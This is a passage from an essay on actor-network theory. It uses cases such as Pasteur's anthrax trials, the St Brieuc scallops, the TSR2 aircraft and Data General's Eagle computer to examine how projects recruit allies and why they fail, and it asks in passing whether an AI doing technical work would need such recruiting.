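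Diesel failed to win over his colleagues. At a meeting of German naval architects in 1912, he claimed that others had merely developed his engine, and several colleagues replied that hundreds of engineers had turned an unworkable idea into a product. Four books about the engine's development appeared that year, one by Diesel and three by people who wanted to reduce his claims, according to the University of Houston. Bryant traces the quarrel to Diesel's belief that an inventor first invents a machine and others then develop it. Diesel counted his own years in the workshop as invention and everyone else's as minor follow-up work. In 1913 he disappeared from a boat to England, and most accounts conclude that he killed himself.

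### Becoming indispensable

A recruiter who succeeds completely no longer has to persuade anyone. The recruiter's project or place has become what Latour calls an obligatory passage point, which others must go through to reach their own goals. Latour thinks arguments alone seldom create one, and his main example also depends on electrons.

In the early days of the telephone, a voice faded after a few kilometres. Mechanical repeaters could boost it, but they were so costly and unreliable that the Bell Company could not expand across the Great Plains, where small companies thrived. An exhibition planned in San Francisco gave Bell a reason to try to connect the two coasts. Frank Jewett, a Bell director, remembered that his former teacher, the physicist Robert Millikan, worked on electrons, which have so little inertia that they might carry a signal with hardly any loss. Millikan had no repeater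 to offer, but he lent Bell some of his best students. One of them, Harold Arnold, improved an existing vacuum tube until a faint vibration at one end produced a strong one at the other. In 1914 Bell had these tubes at six points along 5,500 kilometres of cable. Anyone who wanted to call the other coast had to use Bell's network, and its small rivals could not compete without physicists of their own. In return, Millikan's students gained a new career in industry.

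A position like this depends on every part of the system. Eastman's whole mass market was at risk while the coating on his film kept blistering, a problem he solved only by switching from paper to celluloid. It can also depend on force. Latour remarks that a miller whose windmill is not attractive enough can have the law forbid people to grind corn at home, so that they use the mill whether or not anyone has persuaded them.

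### Pasteur and anthrax

In 1881 the French press was full of reports from Pasteur's laboratory. Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, asks how so many people came to care about its work. Anthrax was killing sheep and cattle, but vets thought it depended on the soil, the weather and the particular farm. Outbreaks were so unpredictable that vets distrusted anyone who offered a single cause, and a laboratory in Paris seemed irrelevant.

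Pasteur began by taking the laboratory to the farm. He and his assistants learned from the vets what happened in the fields and restated it in their own terms. Farmers knew, for example, that a field could infect animals years after an outbreak. Pasteur's group said that such a field contained spores, a dormant form of the anthrax bacillus that Koch had described. This account interested Pasteur's group but was not yet useful to the farmers.

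Next Pasteur took the anthrax bacillus back to Paris. On a farm it lived among millions of other organisms, but in his cultures it grew alone and in quantities that anyone could see. He could now give animals the disease whenever he liked, but he still had to explain why it killed only some of the time. The answer came from work on chicken cholera, where hens that had received a weakened culture survived a dose of the full-strength microbe. Weakening anthrax depended on temperature. A few days at 44°C turned the culture into a vaccine, while at 45°C the bacillus died and at 41°C it formed spores and was useless. Pasteur could now produce at will the variation that had made vets doubt laboratory science.

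Each group had its own reason for coming to Pasteur. Farmers wanted their animals to live, and vets would gain a new way to fight disease. Hygienists had tried to explain why epidemics rose and fell in whole cities, and they saw Pasteur doing on a small scale what they could not do at that size. But the farmers had accepted his research only as a detour toward saving their animals, and they would have drifted away if he had gone on to study the bacillus for its own sake.

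So Pasteur organised a public trial in the village of Pouilly-le-Fort, with the support of the agricultural societies. The two sides negotiated the terms, including the number of injections and who would act as umpire. The farm had to be enough like a laboratory for the vaccine to work, but farmers also had to recognise it as a farm. Pasteur correctly predicted that the vaccinated animals would live and the others would die, and reporters came three times to see whether he was right. One friend compared him to Apollo delivering oracles, but Latour points out that he had rehearsed the result many times in his laboratory.

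Pasteur's laboratory then sent flasks of vaccine all over France, with rules about cleanliness, storage and timing. When people changed the method, as some did in Italy, the vaccine failed and bitter arguments followed. Pasteur always responded by checking whether they had followed his instructions. Latour concludes that a vaccine works outside the laboratory only where people extend laboratory practices, much as a train runs only where someone has laid rails. This is a fair description of a product that needs careful handling, but it also let Pasteur blame any failure on the user. Official statistics were a better test, and they showed anthrax declining wherever the vaccine went. Without the offices that collected them, nobody could have known whether the vaccine was working.

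### Diffusion and translation

In Latour's translation model, an idea spreads only when people take it up for their own reasons, and they usually change it in the process. He contrasts this with the diffusion model, in which a great inventor launches an idea that then travels by its own momentum, and society matters only when some group slows it down. Once the vaccine had reached farms all over France, it was easy to see its spread as diffusion.

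Szilard began as a diffusionist. He assumed that once he and his colleagues had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons, there would be "no difficulty in getting people interested", but, he said later, "I was wrong". Five days before the committee met in Washington, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite. The director of research said he was a gambling man but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. He asked what practical use a chain reaction would have, and Szilard said it was too early to tell. The company would sell him the graphite but not lend it. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that nobody in the United States did an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940.

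Diesel's engine did not spread by its own momentum either. Between the version he licensed in 1897 and the one that sold after 1908, engineers changed it so much that they could dispute whose it was. Lytle (1968) found in *The Introduction of Diesel Power in the United States, 1897–1912* that American adoption was slower and more strained than it needed to be. By about 1914 customers could buy a diesel engine without redesigning it, and here the diffusion model seems to fit. Latour replies that even these customers needed fuel, mechanics and spare parts, without which the engine would rust on the dock. But buyers also had a reason to go to that trouble, because the engine was more than twice as efficient as steam.

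If people are indifferent to an invention, its inventor can change the invention or change what people want. The 3M employee who invented the Post-it note had a glue that barely stuck, and the marketing department saw no market for it. He left the glue as it was and gave samples to the company's secretaries. When they wanted more, he told them to ask marketing.

Pasteur's followers won over French doctors by changing what they offered them. For years most doctors took little interest in Pasteur's work, which Latour explains by saying that vaccines took business away from them by preventing disease. Then in 1894, he says, Pasteur's followers produced a serum against diphtheria, which doctors could give to patients who were already ill. Latour makes fun of the explanation a diffusionist would give, that the doctors were backward and had vested interests and finally saw the light in 1894, but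 his own account also includes their vested interests.

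## Projects that failed when their allies withdrew

People who join a project can leave it, as Diesel's licensees did when they sent back his engines. The founders of actor-network theory studied several projects that broke up this way. In their chapter on a British military aircraft in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Law and Callon explain that failures are convenient to study because the arguments that follow tend to expose what a successful project hides. The best known of these failures is the much cheaper project at St Brieuc that Callon described.

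### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

French demand for scallops had grown quickly, and sales rose every Christmas even though prices were very high. The stock off Brest almost disappeared during the 1970s after year-round dredging, starfish and several hard winters. St Brieuc did better because its fishermen stayed ashore for half the year. Its scallops lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer, and the fishermen believed that customers wanted scallops with coral. Even so, the catch at St Brieuc was falling.

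At a conference in Brest in 1972, the three researchers from CNEXO, a public body that studied how to exploit the oceans, explained the Japanese technique. The larvae grew on the collectors, out of reach of predators. The growers then scattered the young scallops on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany. The local scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one, and scientists had paid little attention to its early life. The fishermen had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges.

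Callon divides what the researchers did next into four stages, which he says overlap in practice. The first, problematisation, means defining a problem so that other people need you to solve it. The researchers' reports gave three other parties an interest in the work. The fishermen would ruin themselves by taking every scallop, but they understood their long-term interests well enough to want the bay restocked. Other biologists knew almost nothing about the species and wanted to know more. The scallops needed shelter from predators, and the researchers supposed that they could attach to a collector. All of this depended on whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself.

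Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point. Bell had earned that position with working repeaters, while the three researchers had only claimed it in reports and articles and did not yet know whether the others would accept it.

Interessement is the effort to hold others in the roles a project has given them. Callon derives the word from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be between, since one way to interest people is to get between them and whoever else has a claim on them. The researchers did this physically with the larvae by hanging lines of fine net bags in the bay, each with something inside for the larvae to settle on. The mesh let in water and larvae but kept starfish out and the young scallops inside. The researchers approached the fishermen through their professional representatives, at meetings where they showed curves of the falling stock and the impressive Japanese results.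 They told other scientists, in papers and at conferences, how little anyone knew about an increasingly valuable species.

Interessement leads to enrolment only if the intended allies accept their roles, and the scallop larvae took longest to do so. Four of the first six lines worked. More larvae settled in the inner bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the bottom. They grew more slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to flow through. Visitors moved the lines and tangled the collectors, and the scallops dropped off. Callon's critics object to calling this "negotiation" because scallops are one of the parties.

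The other biologists were easier to persuade. They could have disputed whether the species anchored at all, since some collectors had caught nothing and the numbers never reached Japanese levels. They accepted that it did, on condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had predicted it. The researchers agreed, remarking that people tend to come forward with such information only after someone else has done the work. The fishermen's representatives consented without discussion and waited for the result.

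The last stage, mobilisation, depends on whether the few who have agreed can speak for everyone else. Callon compares this stage to an election. The researchers took the collectors to their laboratory in Brest and removed the larvae only there, in front of colleagues, much as officials open ballot boxes in front of scrutineers. They presented the count as tables and curves at Brest in November 1974. The fishermen had also voted, for the delegates who backed the project. The three researchers could now speak for the scallops in the bay, the fishing community and a scientific speciality.

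About a hundred larvae from a single experiment had been enough to convince the scientists. Unlike an election, which gives a delegate some authority to make promises for the voters, this small sample was only evidence about other larvae.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. They blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, but they could not rule out that the first catch had been an accident. Meanwhile, the scallops from that catch were growing at the bottom of the bay in a reserve protected by a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, although their delegates had agreed to a long-term plan and the men had never publicly objected to it.

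Callon calls both events dissidence, because in each case the larger group did not act as its few representatives had led the researchers to expect. The raid is not hard to explain, since the researchers themselves had described the fishermen as men who would take the last scallop. They had then relied on the fishermen's long-term interests to stop them. An economist might add that any fisherman who held back would have left his share to the others.

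The laboratory's director and the organisations that paid for the work began to have doubts. Callon's account of the researchers ends with them redesigning the collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen and have them choose other representatives. But he mentions that ten years after the first conference there was an established body of knowledge about the scallops, and the fishermen had become an organised group with privileges to defend. In 1984 each fisherman earned about £25,000 after expenses, for five hours' work a week during half the year. Callon credits the alliances for this, but doesn't say how much the restocking contributed.

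### Heterogeneous engineering

The larvae and the fishermen had both done roughly what they would have done without the researchers. In *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering*, Law argues that large projects almost always face a gap between what their parts would do if left alone and what the project needs from them. Heterogeneous engineering has to hold the parts together despite that gap.

Law's first example is the voyage of the brothers Ugolino and Vadino Vivaldi, who left Genoa in two galleys in 1291 to reach India by the ocean and were never seen in Europe again. A galley was an excellent warship in the Mediterranean, but it needed 150 to 200 men to row it, who needed frequent supplies of food and water. On the African coast, the round trip from the River Sous to Cape Bojador was 1,600 kilometres through desert country, which was about as far as a galley could go. Law supposes that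 the ocean broke the Vivaldis' galleys back into the wood and men from which Genoese shipbuilders had assembled them.

The Portuguese later got past the cape with sailing ships, which needed smaller crews and could carry supplies for longer voyages, and with the magnetic compass, which let them steer out of sight of land. But the wind and current that carried them south were against them on the way home. They solved this by sailing north-west, away from the coast, until they met westerly winds that took them back to Portugal, a loop they called the *volta*. The sailors changed the route because they couldn't change the wind and the route was easier to alter than the ships.

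Portuguese pilots sailing farther south needed a way to find their latitude. In the early 1480s King John II appointed four experts, who turned university astronomy into simple rules for measuring the height of the sun or the Pole Star. Observers sailed with large wooden astrolabes to record the latitudes of capes and ports, and Lisbon later held classes for pilots. The pilots were still the least reliable part of the system, and complaints about their lack of skill continued through the sixteenth century.

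The Portuguese did not try to win everyone over. The Muslim merchants who ran the Indian Ocean spice trade had good reason to keep newcomers out. After his first negotiations went badly, Vasco da Gama returned in 1502 and bombarded Calicut. Law counts the cannon as part of the same engineering. He also admits that the records of medieval seafaring are thin and that he sometimes had to infer the sailors' reasoning.

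### The TSR2

The TSR2 was a bomber and reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) began planning in the late 1950s. In 1957 the British government announced that it would rely on nuclear missiles for defence, so it was unclear whether the RAF needed a new combat aircraft. The officers who wrote the requirement had to describe an aircraft that several departments would support, or at least could not stop.

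| Department | What it wanted at first | What the project offered | Its position in April 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | A new combat aircraft | A large supersonic aircraft with a long range | Increasingly attracted by the American F111 |
| Ministry of Defence | No strategic bomber, since missiles would do that job | A tactical aircraft | For cancellation, because of the cost |
| Treasury | No new aircraft, or one cheap type at most | One versatile aircraft that might sell abroad | For cancellation |
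| Navy | The RAF to buy the Buccaneer, the Navy's own small strike aircraft | Nothing; the specification ruled the Buccaneer out | For cancellation |
| Ministry of Supply, later Aviation | Fewer and larger aircraft firms | A contract for a group of firms | Inclined to cancel and buy a cheaper British aircraft |

According to Law and Callon, these dealings also changed the departments and manufacturers. The Ministry of Defence had not known that it needed a tactical aircraft until the RAF persuaded it. The manufacturers had wanted contracts and ended up merging with rivals to get one.

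Vickers and English Electric shared the work. Their engineers needed a small, thin wing for supersonic flight but a large one for a short take-off. They chose a small wing with very large flaps, blew high-pressure air over the flaps for extra lift at low speed, and specified two extremely powerful engines. When they found that the aircraft would still be too heavy for the short take-off that the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, had wanted, they asked for a longer runway, and the department agreed.

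Law and Callon distinguish two networks. The global network consists of the outside bodies that provide money and permission, or agree not to interfere. The local network consists of the designers, firms and parts that produce the machine. A project's managers need enough outside support to give them time to produce something that keeps the support coming. They also need to be an obligatory passage point between the two networks, meaning that the networks can deal with each other only through them.

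The managers of the TSR2 aircraft never had full control of the project. The Ministry of Supply had said it wanted one designer to be responsible for the whole aircraft, but the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), formed by the merging firms, controlled only about 30 per cent of the spending. The design team unanimously recommended a Rolls-Royce engine, but the ministry gave the contract to Bristol Siddeley, apparently to encourage mergers. The RAF kept improving its specification, often in direct conversation with subcontractors, who also went over BAC's head to the ministry when they wanted more money. The ministry thought BAC was managing the project badly.

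The engine was the worst technical problem. In December 1962, after more than 400 hours on the test bench, one blew up under a Vulcan bomber taxiing at Bristol. The crew survived, but the aircraft burned out. More engines exploded in later tests, and the engineers did not find the cause until the summer of 1964. They had removed the middle of three bearings on a shaft because they feared it might catch fire, and had made the shaft wider to keep it stiff. Under unusual conditions, the air between this shaft and its neighbour vibrated at the shaft's natural frequency and shook it to pieces.

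The estimated cost of developing and building the aircraft also rose, from at most £250 million in January 1959 to £400 million by November 1963. That year Australia chose the F111, which had a similar specification. The Labour Party, then in opposition, made the aircraft a public issue and said it would cost closer to £1,000 million. Subcontractors began to doubt that the aircraft would ever fly, so they raised their prices and gave the work low priority, which further delayed the project and increased its cost.

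The TSR2 handled well on its first flight, eighteen days before the general election of October 1964, but many of those watching on the airfield knew that nobody had yet fixed its engine problems. Labour won the election with a tiny majority and capped defence spending. By then even some RAF officers had concluded that they would get too few TSR2s to risk in a conventional war, and would do better with more of a cheaper aircraft. The government announced the cancellation on 6 April 1965. Roy Jenkins, the Minister of Aviation, told Parliament that the aircraft was "not a prize project but a prize albatross", though he also called it a fine technical achievement.

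The RAF Museum's *British Aircraft Corporation TSR.2 XR220* attributes the cancellation to rising costs and disagreements between the services. Law and Callon put more weight on the lack of a single point of control. Stronger managers could probably have stopped the RAF from adding requirements and might have bought the engine their designers wanted, but they could not have prevented a change of government. Britain later cancelled the F111 too and turned to a version of the Buccaneer, the aircraft the Navy had originally recommended.

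### The electric car and Aramis

In the early 1970s engineers at the French electricity utility EDF proposed an electric car, the VEL. Callon, in *Society in the Making*, calls them "engineer-sociologists" because their plan included a forecast of how French society would change. They expected city people to tire of noise and exhaust fumes and stop treating cars as status symbols. Electric buses with improved lead batteries would come first. Later, fuel cells would power private cars at up to 90 kilometres an hour, if someone found a safe catalyst cheaper than platinum. Another company would make the motors and batteries, and Renault, which hoped to become Europe's largest carmaker again, would assemble the chassis and bodies.

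For three years nobody contradicted this plan. Renault's engineers knew little electrochemistry, so they hired specialist laboratories, which at first confirmed EDF's predictions. The rise in oil prices seemed to settle the matter in EDF's favour. Then the cheap catalysts quickly became contaminated, which ruined the fuel cells. Renault's engineers examined another of EDF's hopes, a zinc-air battery, and found that drivers would need a national network of service stations to change its fluid. Any firm that built one would have to take on the oil companies. Meanwhile, the protest movements against the car had quietened, and Renault argued that better buses and cleaner engines would satisfy most of the remaining complaints. Within a few months nobody believed in the VEL any more.

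Callon compares EDF with the French sociologist Alain Touraine, and Renault with another, Pierre Bourdieu. Like EDF's engineers, Touraine expected new social movements to take on the technocrats who controlled technology. Bourdieu thought people would go on competing for status through what they bought, which suited Renault. The market favoured Bourdieu, but Callon says this was luck, since neither theory mentioned catalysts. He also warns that the car's failure might be temporary. Renault has since sold many electric cars, though they run on lithium-ion batteries instead of fuel cells.

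Aramis was a plan for small driverless cars in Paris that would travel together like a train without being physically linked, then separate to take passengers to different destinations. The Paris transport authority, the RATP, developed it with the engineering company Matra. Engineers kept changing the design, and MIT Technology Review's *A Journey More Important than its Destination* describes how politicians and finance ministers imposed changes of their own. The government ended the project in 1987. Latour (1996), in *Aramis, or, The love of technology*, investigates the project's end as if it were a murder and, as Laurier and Philo note in their review, gives Aramis a voice.

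Latour concludes that nobody killed Aramis. Its backers stopped negotiating with one another and did not adapt the project as circumstances changed, so nothing kept it going. The TSR2 had almost the opposite problem, because the RAF kept changing its specification. A project has to change to keep its backers, but it also has to stop changing long enough to be built. Another of Latour's lessons, which Downes quotes, applies to both projects: "Don't innovate in every respect at once." The TSR2 combined a new airframe, new engines, new electronics and a new way of buying aircraft.

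### Which withdrawal mattered most

Some of these allies left because the technology did not work, and others because they no longer wanted it. Callon does not rank these causes. He says none of the VEL's ingredients "can be placed in a hierarchy", and that a campaigner for public transport was as important to it as a battery. Latour takes a similar view of Aramis. According to a review of *Aramis or the Love of Technology*, he rejects explanations based on large themes such as politics or technology, and treats the mechanism that linked the cars as no less important than the managers. Law is more cautious. He says one kind of element may turn out to be stronger than the rest in a particular case, but only the evidence from that case can show which.

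Law's version is easier to defend, and the others' accounts support it. Callon suggests that a cheap substitute for platinum might have reversed the result of the contest between EDF and Renault. The fuel cells may therefore have mattered more than the protesters, who had already lost interest by the time the plan collapsed. The causes are harder to separate for the TSR2. Before the government cancelled the aircraft, engineers had diagnosed the engine fault and it had performed well in flight, so the fault alone did not end the project. But the fault had delayed the aircraft and raised its cost, which were among the reasons ministers and RAF officers gave up on it.

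At St Brieuc the larvae probably mattered more than the fishermen. If larvae had kept settling on the collectors, the researchers could have started again after the Christmas raid. Even if better persuasion had kept the fishermen out of the reserve, the researchers would have had nothing to put in it the next year.

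## Who does the recruiting inside a laboratory

The three researchers at St Brieuc did both the biology and the recruiting themselves. In a larger organisation, different people can do these jobs. Latour takes this up in the fourth chapter of *Science in Action*, where he admits that his earlier stories began with people such as Pasteur, who were already taken seriously enough to get money and attention. He then asks who in a laboratory is really doing the research.

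### A week with the boss

Latour starts with the logbook of an observer who follows the head of a Californian laboratory, whom he calls the boss, for a week in March. He assembled the boss from accurate details but says the character is an ideal type and not a real example, so the logbook shows what a laboratory head may have to do, not how often such weeks occur.

On 13 March the boss is at his bench, experimenting on pandorin, a new brain substance. He spends the next day on the phone with twelve colleagues, and on the 15th he flies to Aberdeen to see a scientist who denies that pandorin is a distinct substance that matters to the body. On the 16th he discusses patents and clinical trials with a drug company in the south of France, then stops in Paris to negotiate a new laboratory with the Ministry of Health. At breakfast on the 17th a scientist from Stockholm shows him a prototype instrument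 that can locate traces of pandorin in rat brains. The boss hands over some samples and promises to advertise the instrument. That afternoon he accepts an honorary degree, scolds the French press, and leaves for Washington.

There he tells the President, in front of representatives of diabetic patients, that a breakthrough is near but that training young researchers takes much more money. Over lunch at the National Academy of Sciences he argues for a new sub-section for his field. He then complains to the board of the journal *Endocrinology* that its referees reject good papers because they know nothing about the new discipline. He returns to his university to give a lecture. On the 20th he tries to persuade psychiatrists to test pandorin on schizophrenic patients, then goes to a slaughterhouse and asks the head of the crew to cut off the sheep's heads without damaging the hypothalamus. He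 ends the day in the laboratory, where he chooses a new chromatograph and tells off a young researcher who has not drafted a paper.

A second observer spends the same week with one of the boss's collaborators, who works twelve hours a day and never leaves the laboratory. Her only calls come from the boss, from suppliers, and from people doing the same work elsewhere. She says she is "just doing science" and wants nothing to do with lawyers, industry or government, and she is a little condescending about the boss's travels.

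When the observers compare their logbooks a year later, they find that she owes a good deal to those travels.

| What the collaborator had gained | What the boss had done |
|---|---|
| A paper in a new section of *Endocrinology* | Created the section |
| A technician, on a fellowship from the Diabetic Association | Spoken at the White House |
| Fresher and cleaner hypothalami | Complained at the slaughterhouse |
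| Two graduate students | Taught the course that drew them in |
| A Swedish instrument for mapping tiny amounts of brain peptides | Helped to set up the company that makes it |
| An offer to set up a laboratory in France | Negotiated with French officials |

The collaborator could stay at her bench because the boss was often away. Latour adds that the purer she wants her science to be, the longer and more expensive her experiments become, and the more people the boss has to win over. Latour compares pure scientists to helpless nestlings whose parents are out finding food.

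The comparison leaves out what the boss needs from the collaborator, which Latour explains. The boss has made many promises to ministers and drug companies, and sooner or later someone will check them. Pandorin then has to pass every test, which puts pressure on her. Latour draws the whole process as a cycle. Money pays for staff and instruments, the laboratory uses them to find new substances, and the substances support the arguments and products that bring in more money. Early on, the boss applies for grants. Later he sits on the committees that award them, and in the end he helps to decide how much money there will be.

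She also has some contact with outsiders. On 19 March, visitors come to assess one of the boss's grants, worth a million dollars, and question everyone about every project. The boss stays in his office so as not to influence them. His staff have to help keep the grant by explaining their work, but they have not had to find the people who might pay for it.

Latour sees two bad answers to the question of who is doing the science. If only the people at the bench count, the list omits those who make the bench possible. If everyone the boss has won over counts, the President is doing science too. Most analysts avoid both answers by saying that supporters provide the conditions for research but do not shape its content. Latour rejects this, and the logbook partly supports him, because the slaughterhouse and the Swedish instrument changed what the collaborator could measure. But to learn whether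 pandorin differed from a substance that someone had already described, she depended on her rats, not on the boss's travels, and the rats might die of the dose before she learned anything.

### Tom West's two stories

The Eagle computer is a real case of the same division. Latour took it from Kidder's book, which had no references or photographs. In 1981 a reviewer for The New York Review of Books wondered whether Kidder had made it up and telephoned Tom West. West said that essentially everything in the book was correct apart from a few minor misquotations.

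West's group in Massachusetts had competed with a larger team in North Carolina for the right to build Data General's 32-bit machine, and had lost. *Flying Upside Down* (Kidder, 1981) describes how West went ahead anyway by telling two stories. He told the rest of the company that he was working on a fast version of an existing computer, as insurance against problems in North Carolina. He told the engineers he wanted to recruit that they would build a "sexy" new machine in record time, put their names on it, and become heroes.

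Carl Alsing, who managed the microcode (the low-level instructions that control a processor's circuits), gives more detail in *Minicomputers*, a Red Hat podcast episode. Edson de Castro, the company's president, had already turned down two proposals from the group. A vice-president, Carl Carman, knew what West was really building, paid for it, and said nothing to de Castro. In Alsing's account, de Castro found out only when the head of marketing asked for money to launch the machine.

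Latour says that West convinced the company to let his team try the Eagle project. If Alsing is right, West convinced de Castro, the company's president, to allow a much smaller project. But Alsing was recalling events from several decades earlier, and Kidder reports that West and his staff sometimes wondered whether de Castro had arranged everything, including their feeling of being on their own.

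The engineers were recruits too. West and Alsing hired new graduates because they were cheap, and because nobody would suspect beginners of building an important computer. Large firms such as IBM rarely let a new graduate design one, so Alsing could offer candidates that chance. He warned them about the long hours, told them that the group took only the best, and then, as he put it to Kidder, "we let him in".

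Once hired, the engineers could leave the company's politics to West. Neal Firth was twenty-two when Alsing asked him to write the simulator that West had expected to take too long. According to The New York Review of Books, he and a veteran programmer had it working in six months. Firth told Red Hat that West was a "ghosty figure" who tried not to interfere, and that solving puzzles kept him going. He won no budget or backers, but he did first-rate work that the project depended on.

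Firth and his colleagues still had to persuade one another. *The Immortal Soul of an Old Machine*, in Communications of the ACM, describes constant informal battles between the hardware engineers and the microcoders over what to build into the hardware. Alsing remembers heated meetings about whether a faster design was worth its price. But they all wanted the same machine and could understand the reasons on each side, so persuading one another was much easier than getting money from a president who has said no.

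West knew a good deal about computers. In 1978 he slipped into a room where a technician had just installed a VAX, Digital Equipment Corporation's rival machine. He took out its twenty-seven circuit boards one at a time, counted the parts, and put everything back. He estimated that the essential hardware cost $22,500 to make, and Kidder says that a VAX with modest extras sold for about $200,000. This reassured him that his own team had made good decisions. A recruiter who couldn't read a circuit board would have had to rely on other people's judgment. Even so, West promised to finish the Eagle in one year, and it took about two.

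According to Red Hat, de Castro gave the North Carolina team almost unlimited support, which West lacked, but the company shelved the team's machine. Bill Foster, who directed software development, blames the fact that nobody had set a deadline or a cost limit. West's engineers, who were short even of pencils, kept to a few boards and a simple design, and their machine shipped.

### Lyell and João

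Some scientists have to do both the recruiting and the research themselves. In the late 1820s Charles Lyell was training as a lawyer in England, on an allowance of £400 a year from his father, and wanted to study the history of the earth. There were no paid jobs for geologists. The clergymen who taught the subject at Oxford could ignore his arguments, and the amateurs who collected fossils could drop out whenever they liked. He could lecture to the gentry for money, but they thought the world was a few thousand years old, and he needed it to be at least several million. The state might pay for a science that could find coal, but geology could not show that it was useful until someone had paid for it. Latour lists all the groups that Lyell had to win over or keep at a distance while also doing geology.

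João Dellacruz, an electronics engineer in São Paulo, did not manage what Lyell did. He too is a composite, which Latour calls a collage. For eight years João has worked on designs for an advanced type of chip called MOS. He and his boss began with a little money from a joint venture of industry, the university and Brazil's military government, all of which wanted the country to build its own computers. They expected everyone in this movement to need their workshop. But the government restricted imports of computers, not chips. Foreign chips were cheaper and better, so the workshop produced only a few prototypes and had no customers to help find their faults.

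João turned to a doctorate, but no other professor in Brazil worked on these chips. He won a fellowship to Belgium and came home after two years because the stipend was so small. The instruments in São Paulo were too poor to show the circuits he had studied, so he could not reproduce any of his Belgian results. His boss and supervisor gave up on Brazilian research and moved to Belgium. A state committee refused João an automated design machine because the country had too few researchers in the field to justify the expense. With inflation at 300 per cent, he gave private lessons and considered a third job, while the nearby university used his ageing equipment for teaching. The government did ask him which Japanese firm should build a chip factory in Brazil.

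João also lost the people who could have told him he was wrong. Nobody read his drafts, tested his designs or tried to fault his prototypes, and he began to write for news magazines instead of technical journals. He knew very well that his results had failed to reproduce and that Japanese chips were a hundred times more powerful than his. But he could no longer find out whether a new idea of his was any good, because he needed critics with good equipment for that, and they had no reason to look at his work. Latour compares him to Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island where daydreams and perceptions blur, but goes a little too far in saying that João no longer knew what was real in his own field.

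Brazil's computer industry did much better than João. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, calls Brazil one of the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers, and notes that most scholars who have tried to explain this have studied the nationalist technocrats who began to shape policy in the mid-1970s. So others in Brazil may have been recruiting support for computers despite João's trouble. In Latour's story, the support went to people who assembled machines and could buy their chips from abroad.

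### The enterprise and the worker

An enterprise that depends on other people's money, materials and criticism needs recruiters. João's workshop declined once its backers had no use for it, and West's group would have kept making small improvements to old computers if he had accepted de Castro's decision. The amount of recruiting needed varies, though. Latour points out that a geologist working a century after Lyell no longer had to convince anyone that geology mattered, because earlier geologists had done so.

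People outside science did some of the recruiting even earlier. In 1980 the American government spent about 64 per cent of its research and development money on defence and 15 per cent on health. Latour explains that armies and health services had long ago persuaded or compelled the public to support them, so scientists who attach themselves to one of these need to convince only the officials in charge. He also calls science and technology part of a war machine, a description that fits the United States and Britain better than Japan, where defence took only 17 per cent.

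Not every laboratory worker has to recruit. The collaborator and Firth did excellent technical work while other people found the money, and Latour writes that the ability to work in a laboratory depends on how well *other* scientists collect resources. His first principle means that somebody has to find users for a discovery, but not that the discoverer must do it. This division of labour matters for AI because it does not obviously require the worker at the bench to be human.

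According to American figures from the early 1980s that Latour cites, about 870,000 scientists and engineers did research or development and another 224,000 managed it, or roughly one manager for every four people doing the work. Managers do much besides recruiting, so this ratio is only a rough sign of how many people find support for others.

Workers who leave the recruiting to someone else also have to live with what that person promises. West promised a new computer in one year, so his engineers worked nights and weekends. Firth says he knew what was happening and never felt exploited. Another young engineer, Josh Rosen, felt guilty if he worked only sixty hours a week. One day he left a note on his terminal saying he was going to a commune in Vermont and would deal with no unit of time shorter than a season.

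## Do allies make a claim succeed, or does its truth bring allies?

Latour's critics generally accept that scientists recruit people, but they object to what he says recruiting achieves. His account of this varies. Sometimes he treats a fact as nothing more than the support behind it. Sometimes support only helps to decide, along with the evidence, whether people accept a claim. And sometimes he and Callon present following the allies as a rule for observers, which leaves open why any claim succeeds.

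### What the thesis might mean

The boldest version of the idea that allies make a claim succeed is in Latour's story of DNA, where his two-faced Janus argues with himself about why everyone accepted the double helix. One face answers that Watson and Crick had found the right structure. The other replies that each time another person accepts it, "it progressively becomes a more right structure". Taken literally, this makes the shape of DNA depend on what Bragg and Pauling thought of it, but cells had been copying DNA for billions of years before anyone studied it. Latour similarly says of West's dispute with his deputy over the simulator that efficiency "will be the consequence of who succeeds". Here he may mean only that the programmer's work would settle the matter, which needn't involve anyone's support.

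The same pages also contain a milder, causal version. Before the metal plates arrived, Watson and Crick had two pieces of chemistry on their side, the matching shapes of the base pairs and Erwin Chargaff's measurements of the bases, along with the approval of their colleague Donohue. Latour says that facts in the making are always "under-determined", meaning that the available evidence never quite forces the conclusion. Years later, researchers in India and New Zealand were still working on a rival model, the "warped zipper", which he says did everything the double helix did and a bit more. When the evidence leaves that much room, people also go by reputation and by how much trouble it would be to start again. Support is then one of several causes of acceptance, and a popular claim can still be wrong. Latour writes that metal atoms lent strong support to "countless models that turned out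 to be wrong".

Latour treats following the allies as a method when he separates his rules from his principles. The rules are decisions that an observer makes in advance, and he asks readers to judge them by whether they help outsiders follow science further and more independently. One rule is not to explain the end of a dispute by the answer it produced. This is sensible advice for a historian studying 1951, when nobody could look up the shape of DNA, but it doesn't follow that the shape had no influence on who won. The generalised symmetry that Callon followed at St Brieuc is a rule of the same kind.

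Latour's principles, by contrast, are meant as a summary of what he had learned in a decade of work, and he expects other people to debate, falsify and replace them. One of them is that the fate of facts and machines is in later users' hands, so by his own account this is a claim about the world that evidence could refute.

Whether an AI with technical goals would have to win people over depends only on the causal version, which is that people accept results partly because of who supports them. If that is right, anyone who needs a result accepted has a reason to recruit allies, even if the result's truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

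### Who can say what scallops do

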